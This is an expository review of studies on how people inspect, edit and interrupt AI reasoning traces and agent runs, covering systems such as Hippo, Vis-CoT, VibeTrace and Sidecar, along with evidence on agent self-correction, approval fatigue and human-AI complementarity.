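Hippo, the prototype by Pang and colleagues, produces an answer in four stages.

1. The user asks a question, and DeepSeek-R1 writes a reasoning trace.
2. A different model, GPT-4o, splits the trace into topics and sub-topics. For a question about where to go for spring break, "beach destinations" might be a topic with Cancún and Miami below it. The tree appears on the screen piece by piece, and the user can pause it.
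3. GPT-4o also marks passages where the user's own knowledge or preferences would help, such as "what is the user's budget?" Hippo stops at these points and asks for input, which the user can give or skip. The user can also add, rewrite, delete or regenerate any other part of the tree.
4. Hippo sends the original question back to DeepSeek-R1 with the edited text in the place where the model's own reasoning would go. The model then writes its answer.

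An early version of Hippo stopped at every part of the tree, which took too much of people's attention. Users also got frustrated when different branches led to nearly the same question, so Hippo now leaves out questions that are similar in meaning to earlier ones.

In the wedding example, Hippo might stop at "is she travelling alone?", and the woman could reply that her grandmother is coming and can't manage stairs. She wouldn't have to notice the gap herself. But GPT-4o can only mark what is already in the trace, so if DeepSeek-R1's trace doesn't mention other passengers, Hippo won't show a question about them.

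Hippo can also ask the wrong person for input. After the main study, a neuroscientist used it to research how the brain moves memories from the hippocampus to the neocortex. Hippo stopped where the trace described the model as "a bit fuzzy" about one mechanism. The neuroscientist could see why it stopped but didn't want to give input there. A financial analyst assessing a possible acquisition had a better experience, because Hippo asked about the company's market share and technology, which the analyst knew about.

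### What Hippo's users reported

Pang and colleagues tested Hippo with 16 people who used chatbots more than once a week, although 11 of them rarely or never read reasoning traces. Each person considered one dilemma with Hippo and another with a simpler system. The dilemmas included whether to take over the finances of ageing parents who don't want help. The simpler system showed the trace as ordinary text, which people could also edit before seeing the answer.

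Participants then rated nine statements from 1 to 7. The table shows the average rating for seven of them. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two systems were equivalent.

| Rating | Editable text | Hippo | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over the reasoning | 4.19 | 5.75 | 0.003 |
| Making sense of the topics | 5.19 | 6.44 | 0.004 |
| Awareness of assumptions | 4.69 | 6.25 | 0.012 |
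| Confidence in the decision | 5.06 | 6.06 | 0.049 |
| Willingness to use it in future | 4.00 | 5.25 | 0.089 |
| Satisfaction with the answer | 5.50 | 6.06 | 0.147 |
| Caution when reading the answer | 3.56 | 4.31 | 0.267 |

People could edit the reasoning in both systems but felt more in control with Hippo, so the difference must come from something else, such as the tree, the editing buttons or the questions. One participant said of the plain text, "I know that I can edit, but I don't know where to start." Only four people added their own experiences or opinions to the plain text, while the rest deleted text or changed nothing.

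All participants responded to Hippo's questions, but they rarely edited the tree as it appeared unless prompted. One said that the reasoning already "made a lot of sense". A specific question seems to draw out more of what people know than general permission to edit. But too many questions can put people off. If the model had to check with them so often, one participant said, "I just felt that the model is not that good."

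These results are all self-reports. People said they were more aware of the model's assumptions, but nobody tested whether they could name those assumptions. The dilemmas had no correct answers, so the study can't show whether Hippo helped people make better decisions. Pang and colleagues did not systematically examine how edits changed the model's answers, although some participants recognised their own input in the answers.

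Seven people felt more cautious about Hippo's answer than about the other system's, seven felt less cautious, and two reported no difference, a split that the average rating doesn't show. Some people had already made up their minds while working through the reasoning, and one of them said they no longer needed the answer, so feeling less cautious about it wasn't necessarily careless.

### Editing assumptions instead of the whole trace

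A user may not need to edit a full trace if a system picks out the parts most likely to need correction. *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar, Williams and colleagues, 2024) describes two systems built to do this for data analysis. If an AI assumes, for example, that a blank cell in a spreadsheet means zero and doesn't say so, the user may find out only by reading the code.

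One system, Stepwise, takes the user through the task a step at a time and shows editable assumptions next to the code for each step. The other, Phasewise, shows the assumptions for the whole task, then a plan, then the code, and lets the user edit all three. Eighteen people used both systems and an ordinary chat version that completed the whole task before they could send corrections.

People felt more in control with Stepwise and Phasewise than with the chat version, and found it easier to intervene, correct mistakes and check the work. But Kazemitabaar and colleagues found no difference in how often people completed the tasks successfully or how long they took. With only 18 participants, the study could have missed a modest improvement. Still, the lack of a measured difference is a reason not to treat Hippo's higher ratings for control as evidence of better decisions.

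Chang, Srinivasan and Palani (2026), in *Criticality*, went further by having other people judge the results. Their system helps people make decisions based on reports. It divides the AI's reasoning into editable parts, such as the decision's purpose, assumptions and likely consequences. It also links claims to passages in the reports and labels each passage as supporting, contradicting or neutral.

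Thirteen people made one decision with Criticality and another with ChatGPT 5 Pro, and wrote a rationale for each. Raters who didn't know which system had been used gave the Criticality rationales higher marks. This is stronger evidence than people's ratings of their own experience. But besides letting people edit the reasoning, Criticality supplied evidence and advice on improving it, so the editing may not explain the higher marks. Better rationales also don't necessarily mean better decisions.

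The advice came as direct recommendations, which four of the five professionals interviewed by Chang and colleagues had said they wanted. One liked getting "a concrete next step instead of a question". Recommendations probably take less effort to act on than Hippo's questions, but they may draw out less of the user's private knowledge, because the AI proposes the change.

Yoo (2025), in *Co-CoT*, proposes a simpler method that needs no special interface. Yoo prompts the model to number its reasoning steps and ask whether the user wants to change any before it answers. If the user revises step 2, the model reworks only the later steps that depend on it. Yoo illustrates the method with one conversation about treating minority dialects fairly but does not test it with users. The model's question is very general, and Hippo's participants made few edits when they had only general permission to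 change the text.

### Is editing better than sending a message?

Most products let users correct a model by sending it another message, so an editing system is worthwhile only if it works better than that. *Deep Interaction* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on difficult science and mathematics questions with known answers. Users of the paper's editing system correct the reasoning after the model has given its first answer, so this kind of editing is a form of forking.

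On 20,000 questions, the model was right 54.2% of the time at first. One round of editing the reasoning raised this to 74.9%, while one follow-up message raised it to 65.2%. Editing therefore corrected about 45% of the wrong answers, and messages about 24%. After four rounds, the rates were closer, at 86.7% with editing and 80.4% with messages.

When a user edits the reasoning, the system highlights the change, shortens the text before it and removes most of the text after it. It also hides some numbers so that the model is less likely to repeat its earlier calculation. Another model then turns the result into a new prompt. By contrast, a model that received follow-up messages still had the whole conversation, including its original mistakes. Some of the advantage of editing may therefore come from giving the model a new prompt without the full earlier conversation.

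Tests with parts of the system removed support this explanation. Performance fell by about 11% when Zhou and colleagues replaced the edited response with three rounds of conversation history, and by about 23% when they kept the editing but removed the processing of the surrounding text. They also found little difference between their method, which reached 91.8% after one round, and Hippo's, which reached 90.5%.

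In most of these tests, the "user" was a program that had the correct solutions. Zhou and colleagues compared it with students from leading universities on 200 difficult problems that the model had initially got wrong. Within four rounds, the students led the model to the right answer on 172 problems and the program did so on 150, so the program wasn't unrealistically good compared with capable students. But the results apply to users who can recognise and correct a mistake, and ordinary readers often can't find the mistake.

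A system that makes good corrections more effective may do the same for bad ones. Zhou and colleagues warn that the model may follow a wrong edit and then produce reasoning to justify it. Models often recover from mistakes that researchers insert into their traces, but recovery may be harder here because the system highlights the user's text and removes much of the original reasoning.

### When only some people can change the reasoning

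The most direct way to test the value of editing would be to show two groups the same reasoning trace in the same display, let only one group edit it, and leave both free to give their own final answer. None of the experiments described here meets all these conditions, but two come close.

*Vis-CoT* (Pather, Krasniqi and colleagues, 2025) reports a study with 24 participants. One group saw the reasoning as a graph and could mark a step as wrong, delete it and everything that followed from it, or add a step of their own. The model then continued from the corrected point. Another group could read the whole trace but could only accept the answer or ask the model to start again.

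| Task | Could read only | Could edit |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 74.8% correct | 91.7% correct |
| Questions that need background knowledge | 79.5% correct | 94.1% correct |
| Planning, such as arranging a conference | 68.0% correct | 92.0% correct |

These are large differences, but the display changed along with the ability to edit. Participants said the graph made gaps in the reasoning easier to see, which might have helped even if they couldn't change anything.

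The read-only group also could not correct an answer they knew was wrong. One mathematics problem asks for the number of legs "on his farm", meaning the animals' legs. The model correctly adds the legs of the cows and chickens to get 98, then adds two for the farmer and answers 100. A person who could edit deleted the last two steps and got 98. Someone who could only read the trace might have spotted the same mistake, but would have had to accept 100 or try again. The read-only group's lower score could reflect the limits of the interface more than their judgement.

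The accuracy figures need independent confirmation. Pather and colleagues give no significance tests, and they don't report how many people were in each group or how many problems each person solved. They also cite a paper on audio-visual events as the source of a well-known finding about language models.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a larger experiment with clearer methods, but its participants edited plans instead of reasoning traces. An agent based on GPT-3.5 wrote a plan for each of six everyday tasks and then carried it out in a simulation. Of the 248 participants, 121 could edit the plans, while the other 127 had to use them as they were. The researchers rated every plan from 1 to 5. The table gives two averages for the participants who could edit, because only some of them could also control the agent while it carried out the plan.

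| Task | Original plan | After editing, in the two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2.0 | 2.3 and 2.4 |
| Repay a credit card | 3.0 | 2.9 and 2.9 |
| Book a television repair | 3.0 | 2.7 and 2.9 |
| Change an alarm | 5.0 | 4.3 and 4.8 |
| Book flights | 5.0 | 4.6 and 4.8 |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.7 and 4.6 |

Editing made the plans slightly worse on average, partly because three of the original plans already had the highest rating, so edits couldn't raise it. But even the three flawed plans had an average rating of about 2.7 both with and without editing. The currency plan improved, the repair plan got worse, and the credit-card plan hardly changed.

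The currency plan put two transactions in one step, although the agent could perform only one action per step. Without edits to the plan, the agent never completed the task correctly. Users who could edit the plan could fix it by splitting the step, but the agent succeeded in only 10% to 13% of their attempts. The plan's wording looked sensible, so users had to remember a rule from the tutorial to see what was wrong. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

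Some participants could also approve or change each action as the agent carried out the plan. This helped with the trip to Japan, because the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. With the original plan, the agent got the trip right 6% of the time when it worked alone and 23% when people could correct its actions. Across all six tasks, people who controlled both the plan and the actions got 56% of the results right, compared with 54% for people who controlled neither, which was not a statistically significant difference.

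These results may not hold for newer agents. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and a better model would probably write more plans that need no correction. Users would then have fewer mistakes to fix and more chances to introduce new ones, although a better model might also notice a bad edit. Editing a plan also differs from editing a reasoning trace. The agent carries out the edited plan step by step, whereas a change to a trace may not affect the answer. So the main lesson from He and colleagues' experiment is that people often didn't know which parts of a plan to change.

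### Can control make people too confident?

People may trust an AI more when they have some control over it, even if their changes don't make it more accurate. In 2018, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust it slightly. A paper by He and colleagues cites this finding to explain why control can make people more willing to work with imperfect AI. That willingness is useful when the AI is usually better than the person, but it can also lead to overreliance.

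The experiments with language models don't all show the same effect. Hippo's users were more confident in their decisions than users of the plain-text system. But the p-value was 0.049 and there were nine ratings to compare, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Even if it is real, the ability to edit alone can't explain it, because people could edit in both systems.

In Pather and colleagues' study, people who could edit the reasoning rated their trust in the AI at 4.6 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who could only read it. But their answers were also more accurate, so the extra trust may have been justified. To find out, researchers would need to measure people's trust in right and wrong answers separately.

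By contrast, He and colleagues found that people who could edit the plans were less confident in them than people who controlled neither the plans nor the actions. Those who could edit also found the work more demanding and more frustrating. Having to decide whether each part of a plan is right may make people notice how much they don't know.

But their lower overall confidence didn't make them better at telling good plans from bad ones. He and colleagues counted a judgement as right if the person trusted a perfect plan or distrusted a flawed one. About half of the judgements were right in every group, whether or not people could edit. People who couldn't edit trusted the flawed plans between 79% and 97% of the time, depending on the task and group. Those who could edit rarely recognised the flaws either.

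Users could also trust an answer too much because they see their own contribution in it. A Hippo user who had spent more time on the reasoning explained, "So I trust the final response to align with my feedback." But an answer can match the user's feedback and still be wrong. If the woman tells the assistant about her grandmother, it may recommend a train with a step-free change and say that it chose this one for her grandmother. She may then feel that she has checked the recommendation, because the assistant used what she told it, even though it could still be using the weekday timetable.

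Pang and colleagues raise a similar concern, that users' biased feedback could steer the model towards a harmful answer and leave them more confident in it. They warned their participants about this but did not test how often it happens.

To test whether editing itself makes people confident in an answer, researchers could let everyone edit the reasoning for problems with known answers, but generate half of the answers from the original, unedited traces. If participants were just as confident in those answers, their confidence would come from the act of editing, not from its effect on the answer. The researchers would have to tell participants afterwards that some of their edits had not affected the answers.

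## When is it worth interrupting an agent at work?

An agent can go wrong after a user has approved or edited its plan, so the user may still need to step in during the run. They have to notice the mistake, judge whether the agent will correct it on its own, and act before the mistake causes damage.

Suppose the assistant in the wedding example can also make bookings. It opens the weekday timetable at step 4 and, at step 20, pays for a non-refundable taxi to meet the 11:05. The woman has sixteen steps to notice the word "weekday". But the assistant may also find the mistake itself, for instance if it looks up Saturday train fares before it books the taxi. Interrupting at once may therefore be unnecessary, but if she waits, she may lose the price of the taxi.

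### How often agents correct themselves

In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied how often agents recover from errors without help. They examined 1,259 recorded runs in which agents used websites, edited documents and spreadsheets, or worked across several programs. Two language models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every mark. For each error, they noted when it began, when the agent showed that it had noticed, and when the agent corrected it, if it ever did.

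In one run, an agent searching for flights selected the browser's address bar instead of the departure field at step 3, then typed "SEA" there at step 4. It recognised the problem at step 5 and reopened the airline's site at step 8. Interrupting at step 4 would have saved only a few steps.

The agents corrected 725 of the 1,403 errors, or 52%. The median correction took two steps on tasks from a desktop benchmark and three on a separate set of web tasks, although one took 78. When an agent showed that it had noticed an error, it typically did so about one step after the error began. But in 172 of the 725 corrected cases, the agent gave no clear sign of having noticed the error. Someone who interrupts because the agent seems unaware of a mistake will therefore sometimes interrupt a run that was about to recover.

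| Model and tasks | Runs | Errors | Corrected by the agent | Uncorrected errors per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, desktop | 304 | 588 | 45.6% | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, desktop | 339 | 343 | 65.9% | 0.35 |
| Kimi K2.5, desktop | 343 | 271 | 60.9% | 0.31 |
| GPT-5, web | 273 | 201 | 32.8% | 0.49 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 made fewer errors than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet and corrected a larger share of them, so it left about a third as many uncorrected errors per run. GPT-5 had a lower correction rate, but this may be due more to its different tasks and software than to the model itself. None of these models is among the newest, and current agents may need less help.

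These figures suggest that it often makes sense to wait briefly before interrupting. On the desktop tasks, agents left 543 of 1,202 errors uncorrected, so a new error had a 45% chance of remaining uncorrected. About half of the 659 corrections came within two steps, leaving about 330 that came later. An error still there after two steps therefore had roughly a 62% chance of remaining, or 543 / (543 + 330). On the web tasks, the chance rose from 67% initially to about 80% after three steps. Waiting avoids many needless interruptions, as long as the agent can't do anything irreversible in the meantime.

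Duan and colleagues also built a program that uses the task and up to five recent steps to predict whether the agent will correct an error. When it predicted that an error would remain, it was right about 70% of the time, and it identified between 59% and 75% of the errors that did remain, depending on the model. But the program was given errors that had already been found, whereas someone watching a run has to find them first. The study didn't test how well people find errors or predict which ones the agent will correct.

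An agent correcting one error isn't a reliable sign that it will complete the task. Agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they corrected every error, but only 18.0% when they corrected some and 20.6% when they corrected none. After correcting one error, they corrected 76.0% of later errors of the same type and 47.5% of those of a different type. Duan and colleagues suggest that agents can reuse what worked the first time, but some types of error may also be easy to correct every time.

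Nobody intervened in these runs, so they can't show how many of the remaining errors a person could have corrected. In *PLOVER*, Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran an agent on 38 difficult tasks in graphical programs, and it fell short on 26. They then repeated those 26 with an expert who could edit the rest of the plan, give instructions or mark the right place on a screenshot. The results improved on 23 tasks, and 17 of them became complete successes, with an average of about two interventions per task. Some of these tasks might have gone better on a second attempt anyway, because agents' results vary from run to run. Ordinary users might also have intervened less effectively than experts.

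### Losing track while the agent works

People who supervise an automated system are often slow to take over when it fails, partly because they have stopped following what it is doing. Human-factors researchers call this the *out-of-the-loop problem*. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied it using a navigation task automated with an expert system, a program that uses stored rules to make or recommend decisions. People took longer to decide what to do after the program failed, and this delay was associated with low *situation awareness*, meaning a poor grasp of what was happening.

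How much awareness people lost depended on how much control they had over the task. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the loss most likely came from the shift from actively working on the problem to passively taking in information. Later research looked for ways to keep people involved. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored arrangements in which a person and a computer share control of a task.

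*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014), a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, found that with more automation people did better in routine operation, but had lower situation awareness and did worse when the automation failed. The harm seemed most likely once a system moved from analysing information to selecting actions. AI agents routinely select actions, so a stop button may be of little use to someone who has lost track of what the agent is doing. But these experiments predate language-model agents, and the effect could differ in size for an agent that describes its work in words.

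Agents also make people wait for short, unpredictable periods. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of agents at a large technology company. Ten said they often watched the agent to catch errors, and one had stopped a run after seeing the agent look in the wrong folder. But most found the traces hard to read, and watching often felt like a waste of time. Eleven reported switching to other work during a wait, which could hold their attention longer than they intended.

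Pu and colleagues built Sidecar, a side panel that reads the agent's run and lists decisions the user hadn't specified. If the agent is building a tool for planning a shared meal, for example, Sidecar might list the agent's formula for the number of dishes. Users can discuss these decisions in the panel without affecting the run.

Sixteen people did one task with Sidecar and one without, either building small web tools or generating short videos. The median wait was a little over a minute in both conditions. People spent 35% of their waiting time on other browser tabs without Sidecar and 13% with it. Six people said Sidecar helped them discover unwanted decisions while the agent was still working.

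People's median rating of mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5.0 out of 7 with Sidecar. Many also said they paid more attention to the panel than to the agent's code, so they could easily miss a decision Sidecar didn't list. The study used surveys, activity logs and interviews, which don't show whether the finished tools and videos were better.

### How supervision changes with experience

Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer actions individually but interrupt more often, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. Blockchain News reports that by 750 sessions this share was above 40%, and interruptions had risen from about 5% to roughly 9% of turns (a turn is the work an agent does in response to one message).

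Anthropic's explanation is that people stop reviewing every action and step in only when needed. This fits the figures, but the increase in interruptions may have a simpler cause. Someone who approves each action can refuse a bad one, whereas someone who has turned approvals off has to interrupt the agent to stop it. Experienced users may therefore be interrupting in some cases where new users would have refused.

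The two groups may also have been doing different work. The Decoder mentions more ambitious tasks as one possible reason Claude Code now works for longer without stopping. The longest turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. In text reprinted by The Greek Courier, Anthropic adds that some of the shift may come from users changing the settings to suit themselves, since Claude Code requires manual approval by default.

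The interruption rate doesn't show whether people interrupted at the right times. Experienced users let about 91% of turns run without interrupting, which could mean that the agent rarely needed help or that the users missed some of its mistakes.

Asking for approval at every step doesn't guarantee close supervision. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who have to approve many actions stop paying close attention to them. A user who approves everything without reading it has no more influence on the run than one who has turned approvals off, but still has to respond to each request.

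### When users don't know that a run is failing

Beginners can have trouble recognising that there is anything to interrupt. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) observed 31 people new to agents. Each did two tasks, such as planning a holiday or making slides, with either Manus or OpenAI's Operator, which is now part of ChatGPT agent.

Fourteen of the 31 users encountered at least one operational error, such as a website blocking the agent as a bot. Operator generally froze without an error message, and many users didn't realise that it had failed. Some blamed the website or their own computer's security settings. Most people who tested an early version of PLOVER similarly struggled to judge whether the agent was making progress, especially when it repeated actions that changed little on the screen.

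Several participants in Shome and colleagues' study wanted more control over the agent while it worked. One asked for "a pause button if it's going off the rails". Manus already accepted new messages during a run, but some people didn't notice this or worried that a message would make the agent lose its progress. Manus and Operator also let users take over the computer. When Operator asked users to take over and sign in to Google Slides, some thought they were supposed to make the slides themselves.

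Other people tried to guide the agent one step at a time and felt trapped when it treated their first message, which contained only the first step, as the whole task. When the first result was poor, several people thought it would be quicker to start again than to ask for corrections. One said that removing a block of text from a slide seemed to take the agent longer than creating the other seven slides.

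An explanation gives users a chance to object only if it comes before the action. *Look Who's Talking Now* (Du et al., 2019) tested the timing of explanations with 32 people and an automated car in a driving simulator. The car gave no explanation, explained its action before or after taking it, or explained beforehand and let the driver refuse. Explanations before the action were associated with greater trust in the car and a stronger preference for it, but the study found no difference in anxiety or mental workload. These attitudes don't show whether drivers would refuse the actions they should, and more trust could even make them less likely to refuse a bad one.

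### Returning to the step that went wrong

Forking makes it less harmful to find a mistake late, because the user can keep the work that came before it. Yan and colleagues designed VibeTrace after interviewing 12 people who regularly used coding agents. Most reviewed runs after they finished, while others watched the intermediate steps when a task was ambiguous or risky. The interviewees disliked choosing between letting an error spread and restarting, which would throw away good work.

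VibeTrace draws a run as a graph of actions, with failed actions in red. When the user forks a run, the original branch stays on the screen for comparison.

In one session, a user asked an agent to build a web application that suggests meals. After they had agreed on its features, the agent chose a visual style the user disliked. The user forked the run just before development began and told the agent to settle the design first. On the new branch, the agent asked about the design before building anything, and the result suited the user better. The fork kept the earlier discussion of features, so the user didn't have to repeat it.

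A user has to find where a run went wrong to choose a good place to fork it. Yan and colleagues tested this with 20 people who had used coding agents. Each answered ten questions about parts of recorded runs, such as where an error had occurred or what had caused it. They saw half the runs in VibeTrace and half in an ordinary text log. They answered 95% of questions correctly with VibeTrace, taking an average of 44.0 seconds per question, and 76% with the log, taking an average of 99.7 seconds.

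In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) found a similar advantage for a different display in a study of only eight people. Participants took 90 seconds per question with the new display and 145 with an existing one, and their accuracy was 93% with the new display and 80% with the existing one. Participants weren't asked to change a run in either experiment. The results suggest that a clear display helps users find the right step, but they don't show whether users' corrections then work.

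Corrections might also help with later tasks. VibeTrace turns some of them into instructions that the agent can reuse, such as "agree on the design before building". In a test on 20 software problems, repeated five times, an agent with instructions learned from earlier tasks solved 68%, compared with 65% without them. That is three more successes in 100 attempts, which could easily be due to chance. A program gave the feedback, so the test doesn't show how much an agent would learn from real users.

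Automated checks at the end of a run could reduce how much people need to watch an agent. AgentGUI includes a language model that compares the finished files with the task and reports to the agent what is missing. In a test that required 15 files, one check raised completion from 44% to 78% for one small model and from 92% to 98% for a larger one. However, the scoring tested only whether the files existed, not whether their contents were correct.

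### Does watching pay for itself?

A user can estimate whether watching a run is worth the time. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that watching takes 40 minutes and reviewing the finished run takes 8. An error occurs with probability 0.3, and someone who watches catches it half the time. Watching costs an extra 32 minutes and leads to a catch in 0.3 × 0.5, or 15%, of runs. Ignoring false alarms, it saves time on average only if

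0.15 × time saved by a catch > 32 minutes.

Each catch must therefore save more than about 213 minutes compared with leaving the error until the review, which is more than five times the length of a 40-minute run. If the agent makes a mistake after 10 minutes and the user finds it in the review, the user can fork the run from the point of the mistake and wait another 30 minutes, doing something else for most of that time. A catch saves more if the review would probably miss the error and the user would then act on a wrong answer. Many reviewers missed silent defects in code, for example.

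The threshold depends on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Time each catch must save |
|---|---|
| None | 213 minutes |
| The user also interrupts a fifth of the error-free runs, losing 10 minutes each time | 223 minutes |
| The user watches and then reviews the finished run as well | 267 minutes |
| The agent would have corrected half of the errors itself | 427 minutes |
| The user watches only the first 10 minutes, when two-thirds of the errors occur, then reviews the finished run | 100 minutes |

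Self-correction matters most here, because catching an error saves little if the agent would soon have fixed it. Watching only part of a run reduces the threshold by more than half, but the user has to know which part is likely to go wrong. Watching is also easier to justify for short runs. In Anthropic's data, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so a user would usually lose little time by watching to the end.

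Time is a poor measure when an error causes irreversible harm. But such harm is a reason to watch the agent at work only if it would happen before the review. The woman couldn't undo missing the ceremony, but she could still prevent it by checking the train after the run. If the assistant deleted the only copy of the family's photographs while looking for the invitation, a review would come too late to save them.

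Even then, she may not need to watch the whole run. The assistant could ask for her approval before it deletes a file or pays for something. If each run had one request that took her a minute, and she still caught errors in 15% of runs, each catch would have to save only about 7 minutes. But the request has to contain the information she needs. "Book a taxi to meet the 11:05?" would give her no reason to refuse, but she might see one if the request also said that the time came from the weekday timetable.

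## Does showing more of the process help people and AI think together?

Someone who only accepts or rejects an AI's answer has little part in the thinking behind it. In *collaborative cognition*, the person and the AI both contribute to the reasoning. Four tests can show how well this works:

- The pair does better than the better of the two would do alone, which is complementarity.
- The person's private knowledge affects the result.
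- The person can judge how good the joint result is.
- The person can still do the task without the AI afterwards.

A person and an AI can pass one test and fail another. The woman in the wedding example might tell the assistant about her grandmother and get a suitable train, but not know how likely it is to run. After years of asking the assistant, she might also struggle to read a timetable herself.

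### Do they beat the better of the two?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. To compare different tasks, Vaccaro and colleagues expressed each difference in performance in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary.

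On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. Giving the whole task to the better of the two would therefore have produced better results on average than having them work together.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the pair beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the pair fell short of the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues describe one set of experiments that shows both patterns. The AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People judged about 55% of the reviews correctly alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. They identified 81% of the birds correctly alone and 90% with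 the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust their own judgement. If so, it may become harder for the pair to outperform both people and AI alone as AI overtakes people at more tasks.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. From 420 papers, they estimate that people with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, that puts the average person with AI ahead of about 70% of people without it. But people with AI again did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, this time by 0.35 standard deviations.

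Only 54 experiments measured the AI alone, so the estimate for complementarity is based on much less evidence than the other estimate. It shrinks to 0.20 without eight experiments that had unusual results. The agents may also have made mistakes, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage. Still, the pattern was the same as in the earlier analysis, which included almost none of these experiments.

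The 2024 analysis found that explanations made no clear difference. In the 2026 analysis, people gained more from AI that gave an explanation, but Vaccaro and colleagues report no such link with complementarity, where people and AI together do better than either alone. One possible reason is that explanations make people follow the AI more often. That raises their scores when the AI is better than they are, but following the AI can't by itself make them score higher than it does.

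Dividing the work between the person and the AI was associated with better results on both measures in 2026. This is a correlation, and experiments that divide the work may differ from the rest in other ways. But it fits a fact-checking study by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), who found that the best policy was to let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and give people the rest. Showing people the AI's predictions as well added almost nothing.

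A policy like this depends on the AI's confidence being a good guide. The wedding assistant might be very confident about the 11:05 because it doesn't know about the grandmother, and then the woman would never get to decide. The comparison with the better of the two is also limited, because a user often doesn't know in advance whether they or the AI will do better. Working together may therefore be the most sensible choice even if it turns out not to be the best.

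### An experiment where explanations helped

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 people ten law-school admission questions each. Everyone saw answers from an AI, which got six of the ten right, and three of the four groups also saw additional information.

| What people saw | Followed the AI when it was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Correct overall |
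|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and the AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and the probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The AI's explanations helped people use its right answers and recover from its wrong ones. People who read them were the only group to beat the AI's score of 60%. No one worked without the AI, so the experiment can't strictly establish complementarity. But people alone would have had to score above 72.5% to rule it out, which seems unlikely because those who saw only the AI's answers scored 48.5%.

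The size of the benefit is less certain. Each group had only 20 people, and the answer-only group scored lower than it would have by copying the AI every time. In Fernandes and colleagues' experiment with similar questions, people who saw only answers got about 62% right, and summaries of the reasoning made no difference. Those people could ask the AI follow-up questions, which may have given them some of what Cohen and colleagues' explanations provided.

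Explanations also didn't help with a different task. Cohen and colleagues asked another 100 people to complete patterns of shapes, again with an AI that was right 60% of the time. People who saw explanations corrected 16.2% of the AI's errors, compared with 37.5% for people who saw probabilities. That difference could be due to chance, and overall accuracy was similar with every kind of support. Wang and colleagues found a similar split, with graphs of the reasoning helping on word puzzles but not on picture puzzles.

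### Does the person's knowledge reach the result?

In the hiring experiment, people made less use of what only they knew when they could read the AI's reasoning. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong offer a more general explanation of how private knowledge gets lost in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (2025). They propose that people average their own prediction with the algorithm's, and give the algorithm the same weight whether or not they know something it doesn't:

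final prediction = *w* × algorithm's prediction + (1 − *w*) × own prediction.

Suppose a baker's algorithm predicts sales of 100 cakes. The baker knows that a street festival will add 40, so she predicts 140. If she gives the algorithm a weight of *w* = 0.6, she settles on 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 140 = 116, which leaves out 24 of the 40 cakes she should have added. The next week the algorithm predicts 100 again. She has no special knowledge but guesses 80, so she settles on 92 when she should have kept 100.

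A weight of 0.6 on AI advice is realistic. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which people made a forecast, saw advice and then made a final forecast. They gave AI advice a weight of 0.55 or 0.65, depending on the kind of AI, and a human expert's advice a weight of 0.55. These estimates are imprecise, but they provide no evidence that people trust advice much more because it comes from an AI.

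Balakrishnan and colleagues asked people to predict demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm. As they expected, people tended to average their own prediction with the algorithm's using a constant weight, which raised their prediction errors by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, telling people which information the algorithm used cut errors by 25%. In a third, encouraging people to stop averaging and depart from the algorithm's prediction only when they had information it lacked cut errors by 34%.

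A list of the factors the assistant compared shows less of its process than a reasoning trace, but it may be more useful here. If the assistant lists departure times, journey times and fares, the woman can see in one line that it didn't consider stairs. She might not notice this in two pages of careful comparison.

Knowing what the AI used can also stop people from counting the same evidence twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models this mistake mathematically. Suppose the woman remembers the 11:05 from a timetable at the station, and thinks this makes it four times as likely to run as not. The assistant then recommends the 11:05, which she also takes as four-to-one evidence. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the odds are 16 to 1, or about 94%. But if the assistant read the same timetable, its recommendation adds no new evidence, and the odds are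 still 4 to 1, or 80%.

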